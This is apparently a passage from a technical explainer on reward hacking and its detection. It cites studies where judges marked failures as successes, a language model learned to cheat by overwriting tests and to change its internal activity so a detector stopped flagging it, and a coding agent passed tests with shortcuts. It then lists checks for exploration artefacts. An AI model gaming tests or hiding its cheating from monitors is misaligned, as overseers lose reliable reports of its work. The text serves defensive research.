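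Sometimes training against a judge produces no real success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that never completed its task, even though its predicted reward rose throughout training because the judge kept marking failures as successes.

Merely selecting actions can cause the same problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a program generates N candidate actions and chooses the one that an imperfect checker scores highest. In one group of tasks, raising N from 30 to 75 reduced safe completions from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. The paper highlights tasks where the effect was large, so these figures are not typical.

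A detector's accuracy before training does not reliably predict how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a language model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. In most runs, the model learned to cheat despite penalties from realistic detectors. Artificial detectors with random errors worked as well or better at the same or lower accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors as it can the systematic errors of real detectors. Some models also learned to change their internal activity so that a detector reading it no longer flagged the cheating, which is a further reason for caution about inspecting a network's internals.

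### Keeping some tests out of training

The usual safeguard is to reserve some tests for the final evaluation. This works as long as the results don't influence any choice about the policy. Suppose a reserved test misses 20% of exploiting policies. If a researcher trains five such policies and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, assuming the results are independent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

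Held-back tests can also share the weaknesses of the original ones. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the tests for each coding problem, up to ten. Three of the solutions by the coding agent Claude Code used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem but passed every test, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Some legitimate solutions failed a held-back test because they were slow or missed an unusual case.

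Using several estimators helps only if they fail on different policies. Two tests that each miss 20% of exploits will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but may still miss 20% if they miss the same ones. A nearest-neighbour estimate and a count with tiny cells seem very different, but a tremor can inflate both. A coarse count of position and an energy check are less likely to fail on the same policies.

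Another approach is to train the detector against an opponent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one language model searches for flaws in a fixed reward model while an auditor learns to recognise answers that exploit them. The method reduced exploitation in tests of flattery, excessive length and cheating on coding tasks. However, the auditor learns from the flaws its opponent finds, so it may miss others.

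A designer can plant faults to learn how much a set of tests misses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this for language-model agents, building exploits into text games so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used them. A designer could similarly leave one wall of a simulated building open, train an entropy-maximising agent there and see which tests reveal the fault. The share of planted faults that the tests catch would indicate only how well they catch similar faults.

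The table lists a quick first test for each artefact. A failed test is a reason to look more closely. Testers should keep at least one of these measurements out of both training and selection.

| Artefact or shortcut | Cheapest useful test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trembling in place | Count visits with larger cells | Entropy falls almost to zero |
| Regularly spaced states | Keep a random tenth of the states | Nearest-neighbour estimate falls sharply |
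| Shaking joints | Score location alone | Little variety remains |
| Rounding flicker | Round states to a meaningful precision and rescore | Reward disappears |
| Background animation | Run an idle policy | It earns a reward |
| Noise that the agent triggers | Repeat each action on its own | One action earns reward without progress |
| Integration error | Compare energy with motor work and friction | Unexplained energy |
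| Contact error | Check speed and overlap at every physics step | Sudden speed or excessive overlap |
| Gap in a wall | Compare positions with the map | The agent or an object is out of bounds |
| Skills that barely differ | Measure the distance between their end points | Nearly identical end points |
| Entropy bonus that outweighs the task | Record task reward separately | Bonus rises while task reward stalls |
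| Memorised levels or a lucky selection | Run the policy on unused seeds | Score falls |
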